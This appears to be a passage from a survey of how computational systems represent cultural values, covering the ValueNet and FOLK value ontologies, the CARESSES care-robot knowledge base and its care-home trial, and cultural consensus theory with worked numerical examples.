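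ValueNet uses OWL, the standard web language for computer ontologies. OWL ordinarily separates individual things from classes of things, but a technique called punning lets one name stand for both. In ValueNet, "care" therefore names both a single concept, which can be described as the opposite of harm, and the class of all situations in which care occurs. This matches the division between intension and extension in moral foundations theory, since two cultures could share the concept but disagree about which situations belong to the class.

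ValueNet has a core vocabulary and a separate module for each theory, including Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. Other modules list triggers, which are words, frames and other entries that point to a value. ValueNet is part of Framester, a hub that links dictionaries and factual databases. To find values in a sentence, the detector first uses a program called FRED to turn the sentence into a graph, identifying the sense of each word and who does what to whom. It then looks up each node in Framester and attaches any value that the node triggers.

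De Giorgis and Gangemi trace how the detector tagged a Reddit comment whose writer argues that, however dishonest Emmanuel Macron may be, stealing and exposing his data to sway a national election is far worse. The detector tagged it with loyalty because of "dishonest" and "national", and with betrayal because of "expose", which evokes a frame for revealing secrets. It also added learning because it misread "course" in a phrase about changing the course of the election. Anyone can see where this tag came from and why it is wrong, which is harder with a neural network. However, such tags only show what a sentence touches on, so they don't establish what its writer values.

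Lazzari and colleagues tested whether ValueNet's descriptions distinguish the values. They showed a language model example sentences for each of ten foundations and violations and had it write new ones with the roles marked, which yielded 6,844 usable sentences. A reasoning program estimated how well each sentence fitted each description. Only 30% of the sentences best fitted the description of the value they were meant to express, because the descriptions share many roles, such as agent and time.

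A classifier trained on these estimates identified the intended value for up to 50% of the test sentences. Adding word frequencies raised this to 62%, compared with 49% for word frequencies alone. The ontology therefore adds some information, but it does not clearly separate some values. For instance, sentences that fitted care also tended to fit degradation and subversion. Lazzari and colleagues suggest that ValueNet may need finer distinctions. They had no human judgments to check against, so some of the sentences may not express the intended value.

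### FOLK: values from everyday lists

De Giorgis and Gangemi added a module called FOLK because the main theories treat values as independent of culture. They object that Schwartz fixed the number and arrangement of values first and tested them afterwards. In their view, theories meant to apply to everyone also leave out much of what people call values in daily life, such as punctuality, fitness and wealth. People disagree widely about whether being rich is a value, for example, and De Giorgis and Gangemi wanted an ontology that could include such cases.

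They collected more than 350 candidate values, mainly from seven web pages that list "core", "personal", "cultural" and similar values. They then went through the list by hand, merged near-duplicates such as winning and victory, and arranged the result in a taxonomy of more than 300 values. Where possible, they linked these to Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. To find triggers, they searched Framester with the ordinary word for each value. For "risk", the search returned frames such as daring and endangering, and a person chose the suitable ones. Further searches added verbs such as "gamble" and "venture".

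They tested the detector on the first 1,000 entries of a collection of Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled with moral foundations. FRED produced a graph for 944 of them. These contain only 306 different sentences, because several annotators labelled each sentence and each labelling is a separate entry. The annotators found at least one moral foundation in 228 of the 944 entries, while the detector found at least one folk value in 855.

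Of those 855 entries, 635 were among the 716 in which the annotators had seen no morality or only unspecified "thin" morality. De Giorgis and Gangemi take this as a large gain in detecting hidden moral content, but an oversensitive detector could produce the same result, since a list of over 300 values, each with many triggers, will match something in most sentences. They had no correct answers for folk values to compare with, so the test measures coverage but not accuracy.

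FOLK also does less for cultural diversity than its purpose suggests. It records which web page a value came from, but that doesn't identify who holds the value. It also omits values that nobody has posted in an online list.

### Do cultures share one list of values?

The idea that cultures differ only in weights and instances comes from the psychological theories, and the builders of both models have doubts about it. De Giorgis and Gangemi wrote FOLK partly in response. Osman and d'Inverno expect new values to keep emerging, and report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold "categorically different" values.

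The evidence for a common list is nonetheless considerable. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought Schwartz's questionnaire might be missing. These items correlated with the basic values to which the researchers had assigned them in advance, and no eleventh value appeared. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups that supported a newer version of the circle.

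That newer version has 19 values. The additions include humility and face, the idea that Koutlaki's explanation of ta'arof relies on. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that can be divided into ten values or 19. This is a fair answer to the objection that a list that nearly doubles is not fixed, but it makes the list hard to refute, because almost any new value will resemble something already on the circle.

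Schwartz's method also favours agreement, because he scores only items whose meaning proved nearly the same across cultures. This is sensible for comparing countries, but it removes the values whose meaning varies most. He also had to develop a second questionnaire, which uses short portraits of people, partly to reach those who had not been to Western schools that emphasize abstract thinking.

An earlier reanalysis found that the circle fit five of six Chinese samples relatively poorly, although a later study of 10,652 students supported it. Wang and colleagues gave the 19-value questionnaire to 9,590 people in China. Their results generally supported the circle, but some values were in different positions, which they attribute to Chinese culture. Answers to the questions within the humility and face scales were the least consistent with each other, with reliability scores of 0.47 and 0.54,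 where 1 would be perfect. The questions may be poor, or "face" may cover several things that Chinese people distinguish.

Some values are also hard to classify. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of research, treats filial piety (duty to one's parents) as separate from both Schwartz's list and the moral foundations. It could go under tradition or benevolence, but neither specifies that the duty is to one's parents. Some of an AI system's values don't fit the usual lists either. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorted 3,307 values that the AI assistant Claude expressed in real conversations. All of Schwartz's values seemed to have an equivalent among them, but many others, such as "logical coherence", appear in few lists of human values.

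The evidence about weights is weaker than the evidence about the list of values. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, studies of the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey could separate only seven of the ten values. Even those seven failed a test of whether people in different countries who hold a value equally strongly give it the same rating. If they don't, a higher average for tradition in one country may not mean that people there value tradition more. This matters because such averages would be an obvious source of weights for a model like Osman and d'Inverno's.

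The real differences in how countries weight values may also be modest. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites a finding by Schwartz and Bardi that more than 55 nations largely share one order of priorities. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) notes that values vary far more within countries than between them. It compared students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and found several meaningful differences in the behaviours they used to exemplify a value. This suggests that much of the cultural difference lies in the properties at the bottom of a taxonomy, which the psychological theories do not supply.

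If a value such as filial piety is missing from one of Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, an engineer can add a node for it, with its own properties, but must also decide where to put it. Suppose one group regards obeying one's parents as a form of respect and another regards it as a form of gratitude. In a shared taxonomy, only the weights of nodes can vary by context, not the links between them, so obedience has to go under both respect and gratitude for everyone. Because importance passes upwards, a group that gives obedience a high weight then raises the importance of both values, even if it connects obedience with only one of them.

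The notation also allows each group to have its own taxonomy, with its own arrows. But then "respect" in one group's graph and "respect" in another's have only the name in common, and comparing the two requires someone who knows both groups.

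## CARESSES: a care robot with an ontology of cultures and a probability for each belief

CARESSES was a project to build culturally competent care robots for older people, meaning robots that adapt what they say and do to each person's culture. The European Commission and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications funded the project, which started in 2017 and ran for 37 months. Osman and d'Inverno left open how a system would obtain weights for an unfamiliar context. The CARESSES team had to choose numbers to represent real cultures, and then had care home residents talk to the robots that used them.

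The idea comes from transcultural nursing, a field that studies how culture affects care. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) criticize robot designers for working on what a robot should do for people but hardly on how it should do it. They cite experiments in which American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more when it followed the norms of their own culture.

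Nursing experts wrote short scripts to show the engineers how the robot should behave. In one script, printed in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019), a robot calls an elderly Indian woman, Purnima Chakrabarti, by her first name. She looks annoyed, because addressing older people this way is offensive in India. The robot calls her "Auntie", apologizes, and later offers to walk with her to the table where she prays.

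### Why Hofstede's scores were not enough

Engineers who want to represent a culture numerically often use the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries from 0 to 100 on dimensions that include power distance (how far people accept inequality), individualism versus collectivism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity versus femininity, and long-term versus short-term orientation. Roboticists have used the scores to decide, for example, how close a robot should come to a person.

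Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) explain in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* that Hofstede's data, along with more specific information about the user's group, shaped the robot's initial attitude. In one of their scripts, the robot asks Mrs Christou, a Greek Cypriot who has lived in Britain since she was 20, whether she would like to be called "Kyria Maria". They explain in a note beside the line that Greek Cypriots respect hierarchy. A high score for power distance could suggest a respectful form of address, but no one could derive the word *kyria* from the score.

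Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, turn this into a general objection. They argue that cultures conceive of the world mainly in symbols, so five or six indices cannot summarize them. For example, the word "wedding" may suggest a ceremony or a party, and an Italian, a Greek, an Indian and a Swede may each picture something different. Two countries could have identical scores on every dimension and still hold very different weddings.

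The opposite approach is to assume nothing and learn everything from the person. This avoids stereotypes, but it takes a long time, and people who need care may be the least able to describe what they want. The project therefore combined the two approaches, so the robot starts with assumptions that are likely to be true for the person's group and revises them as the person answers its questions.

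### One vocabulary, several cultures, many persons

The knowledge base is a computer ontology in description logic, a family of logics for defining kinds of things and the relations between them. Description logics can express much less than Cyc's language, but in return a program can always finish working out what follows. They keep two sorts of statement apart. The terminological box, or TBox, holds the vocabulary, and the assertional box, or ABox, holds claims about particular instances. A line of the CARESSES vocabulary looks like this:

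User ⊑ Human ⊓ ∃hasRobot.Robot

In words, every user is a human who has at least one robot. The ABox statement User(DOROTHY_SMITH) means that Dorothy Smith is a user.

On this division the team built three layers:

- The culture-generic layer is the vocabulary. Ideally it contains every relevant concept from every culture, such as tatami mats, coffee makers, bowing and green tea, with no indication of who has or does what.
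- The culture-specific layer contains assertions about a national culture.
- The person-specific layer contains assertions about one user, which relatives and carers enter beforehand or the robot learns by asking.

Each assertion in the culture-specific layer carries a number that Bruno and colleagues call its likeliness. For an assertion *a* and a culture *C*, it is

l(a) = P(a | C)

or the probability that *a* holds for a person, given that the person belongs to *C*. They chose an unusual word because the number need not come from statistics. Exact figures are rare, so the team mostly used a scale with five steps: 0.05 for very low, 0.1 for low, 0.2 for medium, 0.4 for high and 0.7 for very high. For instance, "does some sport" might get 0.7 in the British layer. If Dorothy Smith then tells the robot that she does none, her own layer records 0, and the robot uses that instead.

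CARESSES treats the robot's conduct in the same way. Waving, bowing and the Indian namaste are three ways to greet someone, each with its own probability, and the robot picks the most likely one for the culture until it learns otherwise. Options for how far away it stands and how loudly it speaks also have probabilities. The system therefore represents a norm as an estimate of how likely a behaviour is to suit someone.

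Instances also contain text for the robot to speak. Engineers and nursing experts wrote many of the sentences by hand. Others come from templates such as "Do you have … for breakfast?", which works for both green tea and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The topics form a tree, and each instance has one place in it. "Biscuits at breakfast" and "biscuits with afternoon tea" are therefore separate instances with separate probabilities, which gives the robot a little of the context that Cyc's engineers tried to capture with microtheories. The version the team tested had about 3,000 topics and more than 20,000 sentences (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021, *Knowledge Triggering, Extraction and Storage via Human-Robot Verbal Interaction*).

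### From the group to the person

The robot asks first about whatever it rates most likely, but it settles a general question before any specific ones that depend on it. For example, it won't ask Mrs Smith whether she drinks green tea at breakfast until it has established whether she has breakfast. If she doesn't, it can skip the other questions about breakfast.

To learn more from each answer, the team added a Bayesian network. This is a graph of uncertain facts in which each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. When one fact becomes known, the program recalculates the probabilities of the others. In CARESSES, the person's culture is at the top of the graph and points to all the other facts.

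Bruno and colleagues give the example of an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a German-speaking province in the north of Italy. The robot might start with a probability of 0.7 that her culture is Italian, 0.3 that it is German and 0 that it is Japanese. Germans commonly eat ham and cheese for breakfast and have Pentecost Monday off, while Italians generally do neither. Suppose the knowledge base gives each of these three habits a likeliness of 0.7 for Germans and 0.05 for Italians. Before any answer, the probability that she eats ham for breakfast is

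P(ham) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.245

She says that she does. By Bayes's rule, the probability that her culture is German becomes

P(German | ham) = (0.3 × 0.7) / 0.245 ≈ 0.86

Then she says that she doesn't eat cheese, which pulls the estimate back towards Italian. Each answer also changes the robot's guess about a holiday that nobody has mentioned:

| | Italian | German | Celebrates Pentecost Monday |
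|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After yes to ham | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| After no to cheese | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Her own layer now contains a 1 for ham and a 0 for cheese, whatever Germans or Italians do. The final 0.65 is a working estimate that helps the robot choose its next question. It doesn't mean that she is more German than Italian in any deep sense. Such an estimate is still an improvement on Cyc's all-or-nothing agent types.

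A single answer changes the probabilities a lot because the robot treats it as certain. In a more cautious variant, a plain "yes" raises the probability of ham only to 0.8, and the German share would then rise to 0.71 instead of 0.86. Even this may give the answer too much weight in the case of ta'arof, where an Iranian guest refuses tea out of politeness and the robot would record a dislike of tea. The engineers could program it to ask again, since the ontology can include social norms, but it would still have to determine which refusal is sincere.

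A probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so no number of Japanese habits would raise the robot's estimate that the woman from Alto Adige had a Japanese side. Her answers also affect the estimates for other topics only by changing the probabilities for her culture. If the robot were already certain that she was Italian, her answer about ham would not change its estimate about cheese. The model therefore treats the habits of people within one nation as largely unrelated, apart from the links between a topic and its subtopics. Among the Betsileo, however, knowledge of wild plants differed between women and men, so a person who knows one herb probably knows others. Engineers can add links for such patterns only once someone has identified them.

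### Testing the guesses

Bruno and colleagues first tested the method without a robot. They put 122 questions about food, sport, holidays and manners online, and 124 Italians and 35 Germans answered them. The researchers had already used web documents to estimate how likely each habit was. They then replayed each person's answers, let different methods choose the order of the questions, and counted how many questions each method needed to find the things the person had said yes to.

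The Bayesian method that skips branches needed fewer than half as many questions as a random order to find half of the yes answers. It needed about 60% as many to find all of them, but only among the people for whom skipping missed nothing, who were 35% of the Italians and 26% of the Germans. Skipping can miss yes answers because people are inconsistent, so someone who says they don't have breakfast may go on to mention a morning coffee. The cautious variant did about as well and missed no yes answers.

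Even when the network started with a high probability that an Italian was Japanese, it did better than the random order, and in more than 85% of the tests it ended up with the nationality the person had declared. For Germans living in Italy, starting from Italian generally worked better than starting from German, which supports treating a person as a mixture of cultures.

Random order is a weak baseline, though, because it can mean asking an Italian about the Japanese emperor's birthday before asking about coffee. Asking everyone about the most popular habits first, regardless of nationality, would have been a tougher comparison. The experiment was also limited to three cultures and yes-or-no topics, and it could only identify habits already on the list.

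### One vocabulary for all cultures

Recchiuto and Sgorbissa write that two cultures in their model "do not differ in their concepts and relations". Every concept is in the shared vocabulary, and any concept a culture lacks has a probability at or near zero for that culture. As a custom dies out, its probability falls, but its concept stays in the vocabulary.

The cultures share one vocabulary mainly to avoid stereotypes. An elderly Englishwoman is unlikely to sleep on a tatami, but if she does, a robot whose vocabulary for English culture left out tatamis could not record the fact when she told it. A shared vocabulary also makes the arithmetic above possible, because the network can only weigh Italian against German if both have a number for the same thing.

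Recchiuto and Sgorbissa connect the design to a dispute in anthropology known as the ontological turn. The usual assumption is that there is one world, which each culture represents through its own worldview. Some anthropologists have suggested speaking of many worlds instead. In 2008 a debating group at the University of Manchester debated the motion that "ontology is just another word for culture". Recchiuto and Sgorbissa think computer ontologies bring the two sides together, because a computer ontology is a representation whether one believes that it represents a world or a view of one.

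That is true of the file, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. CARESSES assumes that a single list of concepts can serve every world, which anyone who takes the idea of many worlds seriously will doubt. In practice, the design treats cultural differences as differences in worldview, since it has one inventory of things that could exist or matter, and cultures differ in how much of it they use.

A worldview may divide things up differently, however. The Betsileo hold that people become adults at about forty. The engineers could handle this by adding a second class, "adult in the Betsileo sense", and giving it a high probability for the Betsileo and a low one for everyone else. Since the vocabulary is meant to be a union of what all cultures have, it can always grow in this way. But somebody has to notice that the existing class doesn't fit, and engineers in Genoa are as badly placed for this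 as Cyc's team in Texas. (Some projects have let a community draw up the categories instead.)

Adding classes doesn't help when cultures connect the same things differently, because the ontology uses the same connections for every culture. This is harmless for green tea, which is a kind of tea for everyone. But in a published extract from the conversation tree, yoga is grouped with prayer and meditation in the branch on religion, while many English people would group it with exercise. The engineers can enter yoga under sport as well, but if they don't, a robot that skips branches will never mention yoga to someone who has just said they aren't religious.

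A low probability can also mean different things. A value of 0.05 for natto at breakfast in Italy means that Italians could eat it but rarely do. The number is just as low if a culture has no notion of something. For a robot choosing what to chat about, the difference hardly matters, since it should avoid the subject either way. But the number is inadequate as a description of a worldview, because it doesn't distinguish rejecting an idea from never having had it. A low number can also be wrong when a culture lacks a term for something it knows well. The Betsileo, for example, have no single term for wild edible plants, but they eat them.

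The objection to Hofstede therefore applies in part to CARESSES. Thousands of probabilities describe a culture far better than five indices, and they can record whether Indian weddings usually include a particular rite. But what the rite means to the guests would be stored as prose, in the sentences that experts wrote for the robot to say. One of these explains that in Hinduism good karma leads to a rewarding next birth. The robot can recite this at the right moment, but its reasoning program, which computes with numbers, cannot draw any conclusion from it.

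Hand-written text does have an advantage in a care home. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) points out that it lets experts control what the robot says, which matters with frail older people, and that chatbots that collect their material from the internet may not be suitable for them.

This design limits the robot to topics that someone has thought to include. In July 2019 a care home resident in the UK told a CARESSES robot that he wanted to talk about his wife, who had died at 71. The robot replied that English people were traditionally Protestants or Catholics. The engineers fixed the bug responsible, and the next day he and the robot had a long conversation about her. The episode also led them to ask what would have happened if "wife" had not been in the vocabulary. They have since developed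 ways for users to add a missing concept by talking to the robot, but when it asks where the concept belongs, the user has to place it in the existing hierarchy.

### The trial in care homes

The resident was taking part in a trial that Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) report in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*. It took place in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The researchers randomly assigned residents to a culturally competent robot, a more limited control robot, or their usual care alone. Both robots were Peppers, which are humanoid and about four feet tall. Residents had a robot for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and could talk to it, play games, watch videos, listen to music and call their families. Of the 35 residents who started, 33 finished: 12 with the culturally competent robot, 11 with the control robot and 10 with neither.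 Of those 33, fifteen described themselves as primarily English, fifteen as Indian and three as Japanese. Their average age was 82.

*Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers took the cultural knowledge out of the control robot. They gave every topic a likeliness of 0.5, including Hinduism, which has 0.84 in the Indian layer. They also removed the culture-specific sentences, cut the deeper branches of the conversation tree and left out the Bayesian network. The control robot could still remember what a resident told it.

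The control robot, however, in effect picks its manners at random from several cultures, so it will often be wrong. In a sample conversation with a fictional Englishwoman, it greets her with a namaste, calls her "auntie", suggests the film *Rashomon* and asks whether she likes Japanese food. A control robot with bland manners that suited nearly everyone would have made the comparison more demanding.

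These are the average scores before and after. For perceived cultural competence, the first score is from the end of week one.

| | Experimental robot | Control robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness (8–32, higher is lonelier) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

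For emotional wellbeing, the difference between the experimental robot and usual care was large and statistically significant (partial eta squared = 0.258, p = 0.019). A resident's group accounted for about 26% of the variation in final scores that starting scores did not explain. When the two robot groups were combined and compared with usual care, partial eta squared was 0.146 (p = 0.031). For loneliness, partial eta squared for the experimental robot relative to usual care was 0.072, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

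The wellbeing result is weaker than it looks. It comes more from a 15-point fall among residents without a robot than from a rise among those with one, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot. Wellbeing was also the only one of twelve outcomes to reach significance in either comparison, and they don't mention correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

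A comparison with usual care can't show whether the cultural knowledge helped, because a robot that plays music and calls someone's daughter might cheer them up without it. The comparison between the two robots is the relevant test. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significance test for perceived cultural competence. Calculated from their averages, the experimental robot's lead at the end was about a third of a standard deviation. With groups of 12 and 11, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so this one could have missed a useful effect or produced the lead by chance. Their totals show a gain of 1.6 points with the experimental robot and 1.8 with the control robot, although they write that scores improved more with the experimental robot.

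The paper's text reports a nearly significant advantage in overall mental health for the experimental robot over the control robot (p = 0.065), but its table assigns the same figures to the comparison with usual care. Even a clear advantage would have been hard to interpret because the robots differed in four ways at once. Any benefit might have come from the better sentences rather than the probabilities.

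Recchiuto and colleagues expect the two robots to behave alike after enough time with a resident, because what the resident says gradually replaces the robot's initial assumptions. If so, group-level knowledge gives an early advantage, which should show in how often each robot guesses correctly in the first few conversations. The trial's questionnaires did not measure this. The online test with Italians and Germans came closer to measuring it, but did not cover English or Indian culture, to which 30 of the 33 residents belonged.

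## Cultural consensus theory: estimating what a group knows from who agrees with whom

In CARESSES, experts and engineers estimated how likely each habit was in a culture, whereas cultural consensus theory works from the members' own answers to a questionnaire. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which of the people they interview know them. The method estimates both at once. It produces a consensus key (its best estimate of the answers the group shares) and a competence score for each person (the estimated chance that the person knows the shared answer). This score measures how well someone knows their own culture, not the skill with other cultures that makes a care robot "culturally competent".

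The method relies on the fact that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing do. Tennis players, for instance, would give nearly the same answers to a quiz about tennis, while the answers of people who don't play would vary widely. Romney and colleagues cite the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. By this measure, women knew more about manioc than men.

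### From matching answers to competence

The model makes three assumptions:

- **Common truth.** Each question has one correct answer, and it is the same for everyone in the group.
- **Local independence.** People answer separately, so any agreement between them comes from what each knows of the correct answers.
- **Equal difficulty.** Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

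Let *D* be a person's competence and *L* the number of answers to choose from. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses, and is right one time in *L*. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

Two people, *i* and *j*, can give the same answer in several ways. Both may know it, which has probability DᵢDⱼ. One may know it while the other guesses correctly, which has probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L. Or neither knows it and they happen to make the same guess, which has probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L. These add up to

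P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The researcher can count how often two people match without knowing a single correct answer. If *M* is the proportion of questions on which they match, rearranging the formula gives

DᵢDⱼ = (L·M − 1)/(L − 1)

One pair reveals only the product of two competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three competences.

Suppose Maryam, Dariush and Sara each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about ta'arof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, such as whether an employee should accept at once when the boss offers coffee. If two of them give the same answer to a proportion M of the questions, their agreement corrected for guessing is 2M − 1.

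| Pair | Same answer | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Maryam and Dariush | 77 of 100 | 0.54 |
| Maryam and Sara | 68 of 100 | 0.36 |
| Dariush and Sara | 62 of 100 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Maryam and dividing by the third leaves the square of her competence:

D² = (0.54 × 0.36)/0.24 = 0.81

Maryam's competence is therefore 0.9. Dividing her products by 0.9 gives the competence of the other two, 0.6 for Dariush and 0.4 for Sara. Including lucky guesses, Maryam should be right on 95% of the questions, Dariush on 80% and Sara on 70%.

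The next step is to work out the key. Suppose that on one question Maryam answers no and the other two answer yes. If the correct answer is no, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.057. If it is yes, the probability is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.028. Starting from even odds, Bayes's rule gives

P(no) = 0.057/(0.057 + 0.028) ≈ 0.67

So the key records "no", although two of the three people said yes. It also records that this answer is uncertain. If all three had agreed, the probability would have been above 0.99.

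The figures in this example fit together exactly, which real answers never do. A larger group also has many more pairs than people, so Romney and colleagues look for the competences that come closest to explaining all the matches at once. They do this with factor analysis, a technique that finds the main patterns, or factors, in a table of numbers. It also provides a check on the assumptions. If all agreement comes from a single key, one factor should account for most of the table, and everyone should have a positive score on it. By a common rule of thumb, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second. (The usual measure of a factor's size is a number called its eigenvalue.)

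Ta'arof may not fully fit the method's assumptions. People who want to seem courteous to the interviewer might all overstate how often one should refuse, and the method would count this shared habit as knowledge. The assumption that all questions are equally difficult is also doubtful where knowledge follows the division of labour. A Betsileo woman may know most of the herbs near the village but few of the plants in the distant pastures, and a single competence score would misrepresent her knowledge of both. Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm in simulations, though they warn against trusting the inferred answer to any one question too much.

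### How many informants are enough

Romney and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Competence scores calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with scores calculated from the real answers. The inferred answer key was right on 39 questions. It was wrong on the other because most of the students believed that an actor named Burton, rather than Kirk Douglas, played Spartacus. The method finds what a group agrees on, so the key includes the group's shared mistakes. This matters less for questions of manners, which may have no correct answer apart from what people agree on.

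They then kept only four students, two with high scores and two with low ones, and still recovered 37 of the 40 answers. All three errors were on questions that had split the four evenly. But each of the two best students had got 36 right, so pooling the answers added only one more correct answer. The more useful result is that the method identified those two students without an answer key.

The number of informants a researcher needs depends on how much the informants know. If their average competence is 0.7, nine are enough to determine the answers to at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. If it is 0.5, the number rises to 23. One textbook on psychological testing recommends much larger samples, of 300 to 1,000 people. Romney and colleagues attribute the difference to their strict assumptions and to the high agreement they expect on cultural matters, so the smaller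 samples are reliable only if those assumptions hold.

Their last test used field data that Susan Weller, one of the three, had collected in a Guatemalan town. She asked people to sort 27 diseases, first by whether they were contagious and then by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. On contagion, the 24 informants clearly shared an answer key. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. On hot and cold remedies, the first two factors were nearly equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need which remedies.

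### Does agreement make something cultural?

Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, objects to that conclusion. Beliefs about hot and cold remedies go back to Hippocrates's theory of bodily humours, and almost everyone who holds them must have learned them from someone else. They are cultural by nearly any definition, yet they fail the test. The opposite can also happen. Aunger cites a study in which Americans, who have no such medical tradition, sorted foods into hot and cold as consistently as people who have one, apparently by using what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature. He proposes that a belief is cultural if people learn it from others, however many people hold it.

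For someone building an AI system, the American result is fairly harmless. If nearly everyone in a country would call a food hot, the system can use that fact whether or not anyone taught them to. The Guatemalan result is more worrying, since a designer who trusted the test would leave out a living tradition because its followers disagree with one another.

Aunger also tested how stable the keys are. He had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about the foods they avoid. The key changed when he removed the youngest informants, chose different questions or coded the answers differently. Keys from random samples of different sizes within one ethnic group differed almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Competence scores also depended on whom he included, and the people with the highest scores were not the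 better educated or the recognized keepers of tradition. Aunger admits that some of these changes break the unwritten rules of the method. But different fieldworkers will always interview different people, so the differences between random samples are hard to dismiss.

His other objection, a political one, is that a consensus may serve some members' interests and work against those of others, and that the powerful may have done the most to create it. The method makes this worse because it weights people by how well they agree with the rest. Someone who knows a norm but rejects it gets the same low score as someone who has never learned it, and then has less influence on the key. Asking "What do people here expect?" instead of "What should one do?" would help, since a dissenter can correctly report what others expect, but the key would then describe expectations and leave out the dispute.

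### Culture as traits that people share and pass on

Birukou, Blanzieri and colleagues (2009), in *A Formal Definition of Culture*, combine sharing with Aunger's criterion of transmission. They start from individuals, each of whom has a set of traits, such as knowing a fact, following a rule or eating with chopsticks. A set of traits is a culture of a group if it meets three conditions:

- at least two members share each trait
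- every member has at least one of the traits
- someone, inside or outside the group, has passed each trait on to a member

If every member has every trait in the set, it is a strong culture. Otherwise it is a weak one.

In their example, four Europeans and Toru, who is from Japan, all know that cappuccino is coffee. This is the only trait all five share, but it is not part of their culture because nobody passed it on to them. Eating with chopsticks is part of their culture because Charlie taught Toru and Toru taught Maria, even though the other two can't do it. Everyone except Toru knows that Dante wrote the *Divine Comedy*, and when Charlie tells Toru, the fact becomes part of the group's strong culture.

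This definition doesn't require a single correct answer to each question. Christianity and Buddhism could both belong to the weak culture of one group, and so could opposite views on hot and cold remedies. The drawback is that the definition counts a trait shared by two people out of a million as much as one that everybody has. Researchers also can't use it to discover a culture, since they must already know who has which traits and how they got them. Birukou and colleagues acknowledge that inferring traits from behaviour is hard, and suggest starting with online communities, where software logs record what people do.

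They also assume that nobody ever loses a trait, so a custom can disappear only when the people who have it leave the group. Eriksson and colleagues measured shifts in everyday norms over twenty years that would be impossible if people could gain attitudes but never lose them. Cultural consensus theory doesn't model change either, but a researcher can repeat the questionnaire and compare the answer keys.

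### Several keys in one population

The assumption of one common truth is the hardest to defend for a whole country, and later models drop it. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) sorts people into one group, then two, then three and so on. For each number of groups, a program repeatedly estimates each group's typical answers and moves people to the group they fit best. A penalty for each added group keeps the program from adding a group for every difference of opinion.

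When they applied this to the Guatemalan data, they also found one group on contagion, but two on hot and cold remedies. The two groups agreed about 13 of the diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. Opposite patterns are expected here, because these diseases were chosen because the groups disagree about them. But the sorting did not use the answers on contagion, so it is striking how closely both groups' remedies tracked contagion, with correlations of 0.79 and −0.85. The apparent lack of shared belief was at least partly a conflict between two rules. Romney and colleagues had missed this when they looked for a second culture by separately analyzing the 12 informants with positive scores.

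The same paper shows how a standard check can mislead. Mueller and Veinott analyzed 19 US Senate votes that mattered to trade unions. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, which easily passes the rule of thumb for a single consensus. But more than half of the senators had negative scores on it, because the two parties were voting against each other. Without any information about party, mixture modelling found two groups that were almost entirely Democratic and two that were almost entirely Republican.

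Other researchers have extended the theory to more kinds of answers. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) develops a version for ratings on a continuous scale that can detect several cultures. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ordered categories such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Both models also account for differences in question difficulty and in how people use a scale.

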